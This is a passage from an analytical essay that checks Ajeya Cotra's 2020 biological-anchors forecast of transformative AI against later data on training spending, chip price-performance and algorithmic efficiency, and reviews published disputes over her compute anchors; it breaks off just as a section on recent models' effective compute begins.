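XPT participants answered two years after Cotra, when GPT-3 was already public. The superforecasters' median for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and a typical 90% range was $10 million to $70 million. The experts' median was $60 million, according to the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. OpenAI passed the superforecasters' figure the same year they gave it, when it trained GPT-4 for about $50 million.

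GPT-4's cost still fell within the forecast range, and the participants could not have known it, because OpenAI announced the model only in March 2023. Their forecasts of later growth were much less accurate. Their figures for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending would rise by 6–11% a year, or 6–20% for the experts, whereas Epoch AI's measured trend is an increase of 250% a year, or 3.5 times. Grok-3 came only two months after the date in the question and probably cost at least twice the top of the superforecasters' range. Epoch AI's own 2023 forecasting model also assumed growth well below the measured trend, at 34–91% a year.

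The teams explained their forecasts by pointing out that costs seemed to have been stuck near $10 million for several years and that companies such as Meta and Google were cutting budgets. One team said that if spending had followed the trend OpenAI reported in 2018, the largest run of 2021 would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, whereas GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million. Some expected a shortage of text to limit models, and one forecaster thought GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. In the end, GPT-4 used more than thirty times Chinchilla's training compute.

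This reading was defensible on the evidence available in October 2022, when Cotra's path looked too steep. The teams mostly started from current costs and added a modest multiple, while Cotra asked how much a company could afford to spend if it believed a much larger model would pay for itself. Her approach turned out to be more useful once investors saw from ChatGPT that there was a market.

The superforecasters' median forecast for hardware in 2024 was equivalent to 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, with a range of 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸. The question concerned the retail price of a processor, so the right comparison is Epoch AI's figure of 4.2 × 10¹⁸, which was nearly three times the top of the range and was reached a year early. Much of the error came from wrong information about existing chips. The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar quote one team as admitting that five of its eight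 forecasters had relied on faulty data. Many had taken their prices from an outdated Wikipedia article and so predicted chips worse than those already on sale. The participants also expected price-performance to double only every 4.1 years.

Cotra's model gives different results for the two sets of forecasts, mostly because their long-run growth rates for spending and price differ. With the superforecasters' numbers, the model's median would be near 2090.

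### Growth in training compute and the length of runs

According to Epoch AI, the training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times. Training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year and chips have improved by a factor of roughly 1.4, and multiplying the two accounts for nearly all of the growth in compute. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute rose about 1,700-fold in just over five years, or 4.3 times a year, which is within that interval.

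Neither Cotra nor the XPT forecast how long training runs would last. Epoch AI finds from 38 models that training time has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Over five years, a factor of 1.4 a year multiplies the computation a given set of chips performs in one run by more than five.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective published on the science and forecasting blog Astral Codex Ten, judges Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices to be close but says she missed a third factor, the length of training runs. It multiplies the three, using a mixture of Epoch AI's data and projections of what companies plan to do, and gets growth in physical compute of 3.6 times a year. The multiplication is correct if "spending" means the cost of buying chips. But Cotra's spending figure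 was the cost of compute for one run, and a run that lasts twice as long on rented chips costs twice as much, so her figure already includes run length. Longer runs help to explain how companies could raise spending so quickly without buying chips at the same pace.

Chips and algorithms keep improving during a training run, so beyond a certain length a developer does better to start later with improved versions. Epoch AI puts this limit at about nine months and expects the largest runs to reach it around 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Developers could then compensate by using more chips at once. Otherwise, growth in training compute would slow from five times a year to about 3.6 times.

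### One run, a year's budget and a data centre

News reports about AI spending usually describe sums much larger than the cost of a training run. The amounts below all date from 2024 or later, and each could be described as "what a company spends on AI computing".

| What the money pays for | Example | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| One final training run | Grok 4, 2025 | $0.5–1.3 billion |
| A year's final runs for released models | OpenAI, 2024 | about $0.5 billion |
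| A year's research and development compute | OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion |
| A year's cloud computing, including service to users | OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion |
| The same, as committed | OpenAI, 2026 | about $50 billion |
| Construction of one data centre | Amazon's New Carlisle site, for Anthropic | $35 billion |

Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was about right when compared with the first row. Like the XPT question, it was about a single training run. OpenAI's cloud bill for that year covers everything the company does with its chips, and a data centre is used for years, both for many training runs and for answering users' questions. Comparing the forecast with the cloud bill would unfairly make it look sixteen times too low, and using the cost of the data centre would make the error look twice as large again.

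She guessed that in the medium term a project's full cost, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, might be two to ten times the compute cost of its final run, and she used a factor of five to set the long-run limit on spending. Denain and Wu find that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so research compute alone was about ten times that of the final runs, the top of her range. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings. Some of the rest went to generating training data and to models that were never released, but much of it went to experiments to find out what was worth training at full scale.

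Budgets have grown faster than Cotra's projected spending on a training run would suggest. If a project costs five times as much as its training run, her $1 billion run implies a $5 billion project in 2025. OpenAI spent that much on research compute in 2024. In 2025 it divided its computing about equally between research and users, which puts research spending near $8 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing power capacity tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Computing capacity rose about 17-fold, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, because newer chips do more with the same power.

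The OpenAI estimate is fairly secure, since a separate calculation from its cloud spending gives 1.6 million. The Anthropic estimate is less secure because its spending and power capacity point to different totals. Its reported cloud bill rose from $2.5 billion in 2024 to $6.8 billion in 2025, which was 42% of OpenAI's. But OpenAI's memo to investors implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters as much power capacity as OpenAI by the end of 2025. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

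### The largest runs of 2026

Budgets roughly tripled again in 2026, but the largest known training run did not grow. If training compute had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, the largest run would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November. The hardware for a run of that size exists. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known data centre, belongs to xAI's successor SpaceXAI and has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilisation, it could perform 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, nine times the compute used to train Grok 4.

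Some companies evidently chose to use their chips differently. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the state of the art, had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, in many cases far less. McCandlish also said that people tended to overestimate the figure. The statement appears in a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

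Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions that used more compute, Vladimir Nesov wrote in a comment under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. He took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP as a working figure for one of them. He had earlier guessed 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for what was probably Mythos 5, in *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*. Both figures are guesses, and the size of the revision shows how little anyone outside the companies knows about the compute used.

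McCandlish's disclosure also casts some doubt on the latest years of the fivefold trend. When a company doesn't disclose a model's training compute, Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from the model's test scores, as it did for Claude 3 Opus. If the company has learned to get the same scores with less compute, the estimate will be too high. Epoch AI's projection of around 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 may be too high for the same reason.

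*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, gives one explanation for the restraint. Developers want to be sure of their methods before committing to a long, expensive run, so they use much of their computing for experiments. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

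Under Cotra's slower growth rates after 2025, affordable compute grows by a factor of about 1.9 a year and reaches 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2026. This is much closer to the largest known training run than the fivefold trend's projection, but secrecy about training runs makes it impossible to tell whether growth has really slowed. The Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP used under a fifth of Grok 4's training compute, so a larger training run cannot explain any cases where they outperform it.

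## Algorithmic efficiency: what was assumed and what was later measured

Better algorithms and training data probably explain how some of Anthropic's 2026 models advanced the state of the art on less than 10²⁶ FLOP. In her model, Cotra assumed that such gains would halve the computation needed for a transformative model every two to three and a half years. Later studies of large models have mostly found halving times of less than a year, although they disagree about the exact rate and some don't measure quite the same quantity as her model uses.

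### The evidence available in 2020

Cotra's main source was an OpenAI paper, Hernandez and Brown (2020), *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Its baseline is AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of ImageNet photographs. Hernandez and Brown trained public versions of later networks until each matched that score, and counted the FLOP used. They calculated this by multiplying the computation per image by the number of images in one pass through the data and the number of passes.

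EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. It needed 22 times fewer passes, and each pass took half as much computation. The trend across the best networks of each year is a halving every 16 months. To convert a halving time of T months into a yearly multiple, raise 2 to the power 12/T:

2^(12/16) = 1.7 times a year for 16 months, and 2^(12/24) = 1.4 times a year for 24 months

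The measured saving depends partly on how long AlexNet was trained. It had almost reached its final score after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have made the saving 30-fold. The choice of accuracy target mattered less than one might expect, as the halving time was 17 months for the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a network from 2015.

Progress on other tasks was faster. The transformer, the 2017 network design behind GPT-3 and nearly all later language models, matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less computation, which means the computation needed halved every six months. It matched a stronger 2016 system with nine times less, a halving every four months. The paper also reports very fast rates for Go and Dota 2, but these come from single teams improving their own systems over a year or less.

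Hernandez and Brown thought their method understated progress because it starts counting only once a system has reached the target. They guessed that scaling up an earlier game-playing program to the level of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could easily have taken a thousand times as much computation as AlphaGo used. A measurement that starts with AlphaGo leaves out that improvement.

### Why Cotra assumed a slower rate

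Cotra wrote, in a passage reprinted by Astral Codex Ten, that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. One of her sources was a 2013 survey by Katja Grace of progress in six fields, such as chess programs and physics simulation. Cotra relied on Paul Christiano's reading of the survey and did not examine it in detail. In his reading, the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 13 to 36 months.

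She then lengthened the halving times, partly because researchers could not yet work directly on reducing the compute needed to train a transformative model, as they could with image classifiers. Reductions would have to come from techniques developed for other tasks. Such a model might also need several partly separate skills, such as vision, language and motor control, and halving its total training compute could require an advance in each.

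Cotra also assumed different rates for different anchors. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, she reasoned that if a transformative model needs little computation to begin with, there is less room to reduce it. She used a halving time of three and a half years for the lifetime anchor, three years for the short-horizon and genome anchors, and two years for the other three, which together carry 55% of the weight.

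Her reasons were sensible, but the same paper contained evidence for adjusting in the other direction. Efficiency in translation, which is closer than image labelling to what a general system must do, had improved several times faster. Cotra acknowledged "massive room for judgment" and expected some readers to prefer a faster rate than the published one. No data determined the size of her adjustment, which multiplied the 16-month halving time by between 1.5 and 2.6.

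Participants in the XPT forecast how much training efficiency on ImageNet would have improved over AlexNet by the end of 2024 and of 2030. The superforecasters' medians imply that the compute needed for the same performance would halve every 1.6 years between those dates, according to the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 3.4 years. Of the three inputs the tournament covered, this was the only one on which the superforecasters expected faster change than Cotra did. But ImageNet is the kind of narrow task for which she had made her adjustment, so they may not have disagreed with her. When the institute applied a similar adjustment to their forecasts, the dates from her model hardly changed.

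### Fitting a trend to many models

Retraining old designs is practical for small image classifiers but very expensive for large language models. Researchers can instead collect published results and use statistics to separate the effect of a model's size from that of its date. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI did this for computer vision in 2022 and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved every nine months. They credited algorithms with 25–70% of the improvement, computation with 30–55% and data with 10–30%.

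Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the method to text. They collected results for more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023, of which 231 came with enough information to use. The test was how well each model predicted Wikipedia articles or a standard collection of newspaper text. The fitted equation is

L = (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

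Here L is the prediction error, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, Y the publication date and Y₀ a reference year. The left-hand term is the error from the model being too small, and the right-hand term is the error from training on too little text. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow. The rates a and b determine how quickly they shrink each year when N and D are fixed, and this yearly reduction is the algorithmic progress.

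A year of progress multiplies the left-hand term by e^(−a). A developer could get the same reduction without any progress by making the model e^(a/α) times larger. Algorithms therefore double a model's effective size every (α/a) ln 2 years and, by the same reasoning, the effective amount of data every (β/b) ln 2 years. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates add:

1/T = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

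If, for example, effective size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and tested how well each predicted results left out of the fit. The ten best versions together gave a median of 7.8 months and a much wider interval, 1.5 to 17.6 months. In the version of the paper presented at the NeurIPS conference, the preferred equation gives 6.1 months, while the summary gives about eight months with a 90% interval of 2 to 22. The commonly quoted eight months is a reasonable central figure, but the data are also compatible with much faster or slower rates.

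One reason for this uncertainty is that newer models also tend to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of scale. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold saving in compute. No comparison in the data shows a saving of even 10,000-fold, probably because nobody in the early years trained a language model large enough for such a comparison.

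### Large models gain more than small ones

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold saving by experiment. They trained a small transformer, removed one modern improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same error. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, an older design that processes text one token after another. All the improvements together, including the change of design, saved a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual savings would give 21.7, so the improvements partly duplicate one another. Including published estimates for changes they did not test, such as better training data, brings the total to a factor of about 76.

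Most of the missing saving seems to appear only in larger models. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. They extrapolate it to 352-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable 2023 model. The better balance between model size and data that DeepMind introduced with Chinchilla in 2022 contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012.

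This total extends a trend from models of at most 29 million parameters to far larger ones, so a small error in the slope would change it a great deal. The researchers also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. Still, their total is within a factor of seven of the statistical estimate. They cite Whitfill's argument that correcting for the link between date and scale would lower the statistical estimate about tenfold, to slightly below theirs.

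If compute savings grow with scale, the measured rate of efficiency growth depends on the design chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only part of the network is active for each token. The efficiency of the series grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

Cotra's model starts from the algorithms of 2020. GPT-3 was already a transformer, so the 352-fold saving was part of her starting point and cannot count as later progress. That leaves a factor of 3.7 from Chinchilla and at most 2.6 from other changes, some of which were also older than 2020. Over the three years to 2023, this is a gain of 1.5 to 2.1 times a year, not counting better data. Her fastest assumption is 1.4 times a year, so by this measure she was still too low, but by much less than the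 statistical estimates suggest.

Her model also treats computation and algorithms as separate inputs. If many algorithmic savings appear only as training runs grow, a slowdown in spending on computation would reduce those savings as well as the computation available.

### Estimates from the cost of matching older models

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) examined the cost of running models rather than training them. It combined prices from April 2024 to October 2025 with scores on tests of science, mathematics and programming to estimate how fast the price of a given score fell. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the decline was five- to tenfold a year. Part of that reflects competition and cheaper chips. To remove these effects, the researchers looked only at models that anyone can download and run, whose providers have less room for a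 profit margin, and divided the decline by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline was about threefold a year.

The result is close to the estimates for training, but it can't simply replace them. Developers can make a model cheaper to run by giving it fewer parameters and training it on more text, which may raise the cost of training. Cotra's model covers only the cost of training.

The highest estimates come from "catch-up" studies, which compare the training compute of the first model to reach a score with that of later models that match it. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The main objection is that a small model can reach an old score by training on the outputs of a much larger one (distillation), and the comparison leaves out the compute used to produce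 the larger model. A developer trying to build the first transformative model would also have no stronger model to copy.

A rate of 16 times a year also cannot have lasted long at any one level of performance. Over six years, it would have cut the computation needed to match GPT-3 from 3 × 10²³ FLOP to about 2 × 10¹⁶, which is only enough to train a network with a few million parameters, too small to write a coherent page.

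The table puts the estimates on one scale. The last column shows the total efficiency gain each rate would have produced if it had held from 2020 to 2026.

| Estimate | What it covers | Halving time | Yearly multiple | Over six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | A transformative model | 2–3.5 years | 1.2–1.4 | 3–8 |
| XPT superforecasters | Image classifiers, 2024–2030 | 19 months | 1.5 | 13 |
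| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, AlexNet's level | 16 months | 1.7 | 23 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, *Origin* | Language models, compared with LSTMs | 11 months | 2.1 | 86 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Computer vision, many levels | 9 months | 2.5 | 260 |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, many levels | 8.4 months | 2.7 | 380 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, *Price* | Cost of running a model | 7.6 months | 3 | 730 |
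| Scher | Catching up with a recent score | 2–3 months | 16–60 | Over 10 million |

### Why the estimates differ

Measured efficiency gains depend heavily on the level of performance held fixed, as well as on model size. Hernandez and Brown used the level AlexNet achieved in 2012. Researchers soon lost interest in that level, and most later networks aimed at higher accuracy. Astral Codex Ten attributes Cotra's low figure to this choice of level, arguing that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where more savings remain to be found, than on easy ones.

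*The Price of Progress* supports this explanation for language models. On the science test, the price of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. If cheaper chips account for a factor of 1.4, algorithms and competition cut the price of the lowest scores about 1.2-fold a year, which is as slow as the slowest rate Cotra assumed. The image results fit the explanation less well, since the halving time was almost the same for AlexNet's level and the much harder ResNet-50 level. The first model to reach a new score is also seldom economical, because its developers were focused on reaching the score. Some of the rapid fall in cost afterwards comes from removing waste and would not continue at the same rate.

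Estimates also differ in how they treat training data. In the equation for language models, an algorithm that learns more from each word has the same effect as more useful text, so both count as algorithmic progress. The experiments on small transformers used the same data throughout, so their results exclude gains from better data. One large comparison of training sets, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, found that most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, while a newly filtered one was about ten times as efficient. Better data should count for Cotra's purposes, because her condition depends on how much computation a developer needs, regardless of why that amount has fallen.

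None of the training estimates includes improvements made after pretraining. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Those models cost much more to run, so part of the gain came from moving computation from training to use. The shift still let developers get more from a training run of a given size, and measures of text prediction do not capture that improvement.

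### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Most of these estimates stop in 2023, and the prices end in 2025. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), is more recent. Loss is a model's error in predicting text, here OpenAI's own code, which the models had not seen in training. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) and calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Under standard scaling laws, the fall should have slowed.

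This is hard to turn into a halving time, because loss depends on compute, algorithms and data together. But a rough calculation shows how unusual the change is. If effective compute grew tenfold a year before 2026, and each tenfold increase lowered loss by a tenth, then effective compute would have to grow about ten-million-fold a year for loss to fall seven times faster. More chips could explain only a tiny part of that growth.

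Algorithms may have improved enormously, or the old relation between compute and loss may no longer hold for this text. Loss on a company's code would also fall if later models trained on more material like that code. The record is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved much faster in 2026 than before, but it does not show that the compute needed for a transformative model fell at the same rate.

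### How far off the 2020 assumption was

For models near the state of the art, every central estimate is faster than Cotra's fastest assumption. Even the slow end of the widest interval for language models, 22 months, is slightly faster than the two years she assumed. The only results within her range are for small models or low scores. For example, at 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a roughly 20-fold saving between 2012 and 2023, or 1.3 times a year. A transformative model would presumably be very large, so the faster rates are the relevant ones.

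Algorithmic efficiency has most plausibly improved by a factor of two to three a year, which halves the compute needed for a given result every 8 to 12 months. Cotra's shortest halving time was 24 months. Between 2020 and 2026, that range gives a total gain of 64- to 730-fold, compared with 8-fold at Cotra's fastest rate. Her assumption was therefore too low by a factor of about 8 to 90, and by more for the anchors with slower rates. Her error on the cost of the largest training run was less than a factor of two. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the efficiency assumption alone was enough to spoil the forecast.

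Cotra's limit on total algorithmic progress now looks doubtful too. For the medium-horizon anchor, she assumed that algorithms could lower the 2020 compute requirement by at most a factor of about a thousand, which would take at least twenty years in her model. If efficiency instead triples each year and the limit is kept, the model would reach it in a little over six years, and progress would stop around the end of 2026. If efficiency doubles each year, progress would stop in 2030.

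But Cotra's halving times were meant to apply from 2025 to 2100, and a few fast years do not establish the average over such a long period. The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar made the same point in 2023, when the nine-month estimate for vision was already available. The measured rates also come from a time when spending on AI research and computation was growing very quickly, and they could fall if that growth slows.

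## How much computing power transformative AI needs: disputes over the anchors

Readers can check Cotra's forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress against records, but not her estimate of the compute needed to train a transformative model, because nobody has trained one yet. Even a successful training run would set only an upper limit, since a smaller run might also have worked. The dispute is therefore about whether the brain is a sensible guide to how much compute a machine needs, and how much the answer matters.

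### Comparing machines with brains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue with earlier forecasters and Open Philanthropy. His first example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that the brain performs ten trillion operations per second and expected a supercomputer to match it by 2010. One did in 2008, according to *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review of the dispute on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, but human-level AI did not follow. Moravec's defenders answer that he was mainly forecasting when the hardware would exist, and that he did not expect that much computing power in a $1,000 computer until 2030.

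Yudkowsky's main argument is an analogy with electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because chips and neurons use energy so differently. They presumably use computation differently too. He thinks comparing their computation seems more reasonable than comparing their power use only because people know less about it.

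Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, replied that he would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, if it showed insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's level of power, and if no better measure were available. He thought computation came much closer to meeting these conditions. Cotra had already made a similar check. Her framework implied that the models of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, which did not seem obviously wrong to her.

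This is a good answer, supported by the scaling laws, to the claim that computation is irrelevant. But a steady relation between computation and ability doesn't show how much ability is enough, or that the brain's total marks the point where a machine becomes transformative.

### Which way the estimate errs

Yudkowsky also argued that not knowing how the first such system will work should move the forecast earlier as well as widen it. He reasoned that knowledge accumulates and developers choose the most efficient method they know, so the computing power needed by today's best method is an upper limit that later discoveries will lower. Around 2006 he came across an estimate that evolution had used about 10⁴³ operations to produce the human brain. He thought it absurdly high as a guide to AI, though he could not have named the method that would need fewer operations.

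Cotra's model assumes that better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky thought this rate far too slow and tested it on past progress. At that rate, the methods of 2017, before the transformer, could have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with only about twice its compute, and the methods of 2006 could have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo. He found both implausible. Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support him on the first example, since the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design was far more than twofold even in small models.

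*Biological Anchors* collects replies from several researchers who defended the emphasis on compute. Carl Shulman argued that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so compute probably explained more of the progress. Mark Xu suggested that every algorithm has a range of compute over which it keeps improving, and that new algorithms mainly extend this range. On his account, progress could stay smooth even as methods changed.

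Paul Christiano offered evidence from chess. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer championship using about 50 times less computation than the winner, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a thousandfold. For reaching the playing strength of 2015, software mattered more than hardware, because the old programs could hardly play that well with any amount of computation. This second comparison favours Yudkowsky, and it seems closer to the case in dispute because a transformative model would also be at the limit of what is possible.

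New ideas might also be necessary and slow to arrive, which would make Cotra's dates too early, as Moravec's had been. Karnofsky pointed out that deep learning had produced most breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and saw no reason to be confident that something else would replace it by 2040. So far, algorithms have improved much faster than Cotra assumed, which supports Yudkowsky's view that her dates were too late. But those improvements came within deep learning, which supports Karnofsky's point.

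Yudkowsky's remaining objection was that people always forecast AI about thirty years ahead, an observation he credits to the writer Charles Platt. Cotra's model gave 2052, 32 years away. Matthew Barnett tested the rule on a collection of past forecasts and found a poor fit. After he removed all dates beyond 2100, the fit improved and the median forecast was 25 years ahead. Even a perfect fit would only be a reason to suspect Cotra's forecast, because it would not identify which step in her calculation was wrong.

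### A range of twenty orders of magnitude

In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, Barnett complained that the model hardly narrows down when AI will arrive. Before 2020 he had thought AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and a requirement anywhere between 10²⁴ and 10⁵⁰ FLOP gave him little reason to change his mind. He added that the true uncertainty was even wider, because Cotra used single values for the growth of spending and the improvement of chips and algorithms.

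Kokotajlo replied that more uncertainty would also raise the chance of transformative AI by 2030. In the earlier medium-horizon example, a project could first afford the training run in 2049 if better algorithms halve the computing requirement every three years. A halving time of five years delays that date to 2054, while a halving time of one year brings it forward to 2039, ignoring Cotra's ceiling on algorithmic progress. Equal uncertainty about faster and slower progress therefore adds more probability to early dates than to late ones. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the safety organisation Apollo Research, also thought the fixed values made the model overconfident, according to Astral Codex Ten.

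Alexander tried changing the inputs for his 2022 review. He gave more weight to the lifetime and evolution anchors and none to the genome anchor. He also cut the spending limit to a tenth of Cotra's, slowed economic growth and chip improvement, and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Some of his changes pulled the date earlier and others later, so they partly cancelled, and the small shift is weak evidence that the forecast is stable.

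David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, objected to how Cotra combined the anchors. If they are several measurements of one quantity, the standard method is to multiply their distributions, which favours values that all of them allow. Multiplying two equally wide bell curves centred on 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP, for example, gives a narrower one centred on 3 × 10³⁴. Cotra instead took a weighted average, which keeps both peaks. Her method suits what she meant by the weights, because the anchors are rival hypotheses. A short-horizon and a long-horizon training run cannot both be the least compute-intensive way to train a transformative model, so multiplying their distributions would favour values that are unlikely under either.

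Alexander also criticized the genome anchor, pointing out that one plant's genome is fifty times the size of the human genome and that much of any genome has nothing to do with intelligence. Cotra herself found the genome more plausible as a clue to how much long-horizon training a model needs than as a design engineers could copy.

### How much depends on the requirement

Kokotajlo admired Cotra's framework but thought its forecast depended almost entirely on the compute requirement. In 2023 he wrote that replacing her distribution for that requirement with one he found reasonable, while keeping all her other inputs, gave a median of about 2030. Under her original trends, the best-funded project of 2030 could buy about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020 terms, so half of his distribution would have to lie below that. This figure is a million times lower than the medium-horizon median and close to the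 lifetime anchor, to which Cotra gave only 5% weight.

He imagined what engineers could build with the algorithms of 2020 and 10³⁵ FLOP, such as a vastly enlarged successor to AlphaStar, and asked sceptics what would stop it from being transformative. He thought that much compute would probably be enough, whereas Cotra's distribution gives it about even odds. The exercise is a fair reason to give less weight to the long-horizon and evolution anchors, but it doesn't establish a median of 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is more than six orders of magnitude below 10³⁵.

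Hadshar agreed that the compute requirement mattered most, but replied that the other inputs still mattered a lot to anyone who accepted Cotra's distribution, since the tournament's figures moved Cotra's median by about forty years. In a later exchange, Yudkowsky argued that if the same spreadsheet can give 2030 or 2050, the forecaster must be choosing the answer by intuition. Kokotajlo said that working through the model had changed his intuitions, although he accepted that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

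The blogger Nostalgebraist objected instead that the model is little more than an assumption that Moore's law, the long trend of ever cheaper computation, will continue. If it does, enough computation for almost any method will eventually become affordable. Astral Codex Ten replied that the model is still useful because it calculates when that would happen.

The forecast does depend on chips improving, however. If they stopped improving in 2025 and everything else in the medium-horizon example stayed the same, the best-funded project of 2050 would have about 1/400 of the computation it needed. If algorithms tripled in efficiency each year, as the faster estimates suggest, less than six years of extra progress would close that gap.

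Barnett gave an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic, because chip price-performance had recently been doubling only every three to four years. The faster rate Cotra assumed has held up so far. A commenter under Barnett's post argued that chip progress faces a longer-term limit, because the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years and the world economy only about every 25, so by around 2080 one factory would cost all of world output. Another commenter replied that each new factory also produces far more. Any such limit would matter mostly for the long-horizon and evolution anchors, which depend on chips getting cheaper for several more decades.

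### The Chinchilla result

In March 2022, DeepMind reported that developers had been making language models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Its model Chinchilla performed better than its earlier model Gopher with about the same compute. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, but trained on more than four times as much text. The best balance was around 20 tokens per parameter, with model size and data growing in proportion. GPT-3 had trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

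Cotra's neural-network anchors fix the size of the model first, and the medium-horizon anchor then requires only about one example for every three parameters. With the model held at 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, using twenty examples per parameter, or 60 times as many, would raise the median requirement from 3 × 10³⁴ to 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP and move the date in the worked example from 2049 to 2056. This is only an illustration, because the ratio of twenty counts tokens, which are much shorter than the hours-long examples in that anchor. Cotra also took the twenty-per-parameter result to mean that a model of a given size needs more data than she had thought.

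Some readers found this backwards, because developers could still train models in the old proportions, so learning a better way can only reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the new balance cut the computing power needed for a large 2023 model by a factor of 3.7, which would bring the date forward by a year or two.

Both calculations are correct, but one holds the model's size fixed and the other its performance. Chinchilla raises the compute needed to train a transformative model if the model must have the number of parameters estimated from the brain, but lowers it if the model only has to reach a certain level of performance, because a smaller model trained on more data can reach that level. Developers care about performance, so the earlier date is the better reading. However, the neural-network anchors specify a size,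 and nobody knows what level of performance corresponds to it.

### Today's models in 2020 FLOP

Cotra stated every anchor in terms of the algorithms of 2020, so the comparison needs a recent model's effective compute since that year. For Grok 4, the steps are:

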